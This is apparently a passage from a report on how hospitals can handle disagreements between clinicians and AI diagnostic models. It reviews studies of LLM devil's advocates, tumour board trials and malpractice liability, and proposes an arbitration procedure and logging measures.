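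Part of that gain may come from helping people agree, because a group scored only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were unanimous more often. Clinicians who already agree don't need that help. More relevant to them, groups with the shared model brought up more facts about the best candidate that only one member had known (2.3 on average, against 1.7). On a ward, such a fact might be something a nurse noticed overnight.

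In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI that was right 66% of the time. A separate language model played devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's advice or the group's majority. When it argued against the AI and responded to what people said, groups became better at judging when to rely on the advice. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect.

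If three clinicians have all rejected the model's diagnosis, a devil's advocate that argues against that diagnosis only repeats their view. They would need one that challenges the majority, and the experiment found no clear benefit from that version. But the experiment used GPT-3.5, and a current model might argue better.

A devil's advocate argues its side whether or not the evidence supports it, so its objection gives no reason to doubt the group's answer, but a diagnostic model that independently reached a different answer does. If a hospital uses both, clinicians in the meeting need to know which one is objecting, or they may learn to treat every objection as a formality.

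Differences in rank make disagreement harder. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior". Counterarguments that an AI wrote itself improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another version, the junior could privately send the AI a dissenting view, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Hospitals should therefore be cautious about passing a junior doctor's doubts through a model.

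Researchers disagree on whether groups rely on AI more than individuals do. Chiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which groups relied on it too much, and more than individuals did. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found that groups relied on it less than individuals did when solving logic puzzles. Some of the groups saw the AI's answer before talking and others saw it afterwards, but six teams are too few to show which order is better.

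### What tumour boards have tried

A tumour board, a meeting at which cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment, is a natural place to test a model against clinicians who have reached a consensus. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small study, did this in the right order by having a board discuss 17 patients as usual before showing it recommendations from two language models running on local computers. The board changed its plan for one patient, after a model flagged a follow-up examination that nobody had done. With so few patients, the true rate of useful changes could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

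One model named the same first treatment as the board for only six of the 17 patients, and the other for only seven. A hospital that sent every such difference to arbitration would review more than half of its cases. The one useful correction pointed out a missing step, which the board could check at once, so a model may help more by looking for gaps in a plan than by proposing a different one.

Larger studies mostly measure agreement. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a comparison in Hyderabad in which ChatGPT and a board considered 106 cases separately, with moderate to high agreement. That result doesn't show who was right when they differed. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, clinicians gave language models' case summaries average scores between 3.57 and 4.59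 out of 5, depending on the institution, but gave the models' treatment recommendations only 2.0 to 3.6. The higher scores for summaries fit the idea of using a model to assemble the facts, though a summary that leaves out a finding can mislead the whole board.

Some boards change their minds more often. Chief Healthcare Executive mentions a review of 1,000 cases in which clinicians changed 13.6% of their decisions after seeing information from an AI system, usually because it had identified a newer treatment. The review didn't measure patients' outcomes, so some of the changes may have been for the worse.

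### Liability for overruling a model that was right

Clinicians may also worry about being sued. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something. In one case, where the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had missed the bleeding too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

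When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its "normal" results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. A hospital that knows its model's local error rates could therefore put a clinician's override in context, for instance by showing that 99 of every 100 similar flags had led to no cancer diagnosis.

The order of reading also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by the same group with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after seeing the flag. Having clinicians record an opinion first may therefore protect them legally as well as keep their judgment independent.

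For treatment advice, the standard of care matters too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

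When the AI recommended standard care, American participants rated the reasonableness of accepting the advice at 5.45 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended something unusual, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings. Clinicians seem most likely to be judged unreasonable when they overrule a model that recommends standard care.

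All of these are reactions to short invented cases, and real trials involve lawyers, witnesses and weeks of evidence. The cases also had one physician deciding alone. Jurors might be more forgiving if two radiologists and an arbiter had all reviewed the images, but nobody has tested that.

Clinicians could harm patients if they act out of fear of blame instead of using their judgment. If the Stockholm panel had recalled every woman whom only the AI had flagged, it would have recalled 1,800 more women. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which may add to the pressure on clinicians. Hospitals need those records to learn from their mistakes, but they can make them fairer to clinicians by storing the reason for each override with the AI's flag.

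### A procedure for wards and tumour boards

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, and most of the evidence behind it comes from breast screening or from doctors working alone.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Each clinician writes down a diagnosis or plan before hearing the others or seeing the model's report | Tested with single clinicians; extrapolation for groups |
| 2. The model reports from the findings alone, and the hospital saves the report | Supported by experiments on copying |
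| 3. If the answers differ, a clinician checks whether the difference would change the patient's care; if not, the hospital only logs it | Extrapolation |
| 4. The team looks for a finding or test that would separate the two answers, and obtains it if the risk and delay are acceptable | Extrapolation |
| 5. If the disagreement remains, a clinician new to the case reviews the findings, then reads both answers with their reasons, in the same format and without names | Screening programmes use fresh reviewers; hiding the source is extrapolation |
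| 6. The reviewer writes an opinion, learns which answer came from the model, and may revise the opinion in a separate note | Extrapolation |
| 7. The responsible clinician decides, records why, and states what would reopen the question | Extrapolation |

For example, three doctors might diagnose a breathless patient with pneumonia while the model's first report rates a blood clot in the lung as more likely. The two conditions need different treatments. A scan of the lung arteries would settle the disagreement, so the team needs an arbiter only if the scan is risky for this patient or unavailable. In that case, a doctor from another team would read the findings and the two answers, without being told who gave each. If the responsible doctor then decides to treat pneumonia, they might write in the note that the team will reconsider a clot if the patient needs more oxygen or isn't better within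 a day.

Hiding the source in step 5 keeps the reviewer from dismissing an answer by reflex, and revealing it in step 6 lets them apply what the hospital knows about the model's weak points. Reviewers can sometimes recognise a language model's style, so someone may have to shorten both answers to a few plain sentences.

A tumour board can collect the written opinions before the meeting and show the model's report after the first discussion, as the head and neck board did. The chair could ask the most junior member to comment on the report first. The board would send a case to an outside specialist only if the disagreement affected a major choice, such as whether to operate. When a patient could die while the team deliberates, the team should act on the more dangerous possibility, provided the treatment is reasonably safe, and settle the disagreement afterwards.

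### What to log

The hospital should log every disagreement, including those that the clinicians settle in seconds.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate by source | Objections dismissed / objections reviewed, separately for the model, one clinician, and combinations of them | Whether arbiters treat the same evidence differently depending on who raised it |
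| Later outcomes of dismissed objections | Dismissed objections that proved right / all dismissed objections with complete follow-up | How many overrides were mistakes |
| Time spent | Minutes per review × reviewers per objection × objections per useful correction | What each correction costs |

In Stockholm, the panel overrode 95% of the cases that only the AI had flagged, 86% of those that one radiologist had flagged, and 43% of those that two radiologists had flagged without the AI. Whether an override rate is too high depends on how many of the dismissed patients later turn out to have the disease. A hospital that set its arbiters a target rate would encourage them to accept or reject cases just to meet it.

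The hospital has to follow up dismissed objections as thoroughly as accepted ones. Doctors who accept the model's suggestion of a clot will order a scan and find out whether there is one, but those who dismiss it may never know. A reviewer who doesn't know what the team decided could check every patient's final diagnosis at discharge and again after a fixed period. For images, the log also has to include the position of each mark.

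The hospital should log how long each review takes, along with its outcome. If two reviewers each spend a minute on every flag and one flag in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis, each extra cancer found takes more than three hours of their combined time. If most wrong dismissals in the log took under 30 seconds, the hospital could require longer reviews of the strongest flags and drop the weakest ones to make time.

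A ward will need to log many dismissed objections before it can reliably estimate how often they were right. Suppose 10 out of 100 prove to have been right. The true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. Hospitals that use the same version of a model could pool their logs to narrow that range. They could also show arbiters the outcomes of cases in which they dismissed the model's objection. Warren and colleagues suggest that such feedback may help readers learn when to trust the model.
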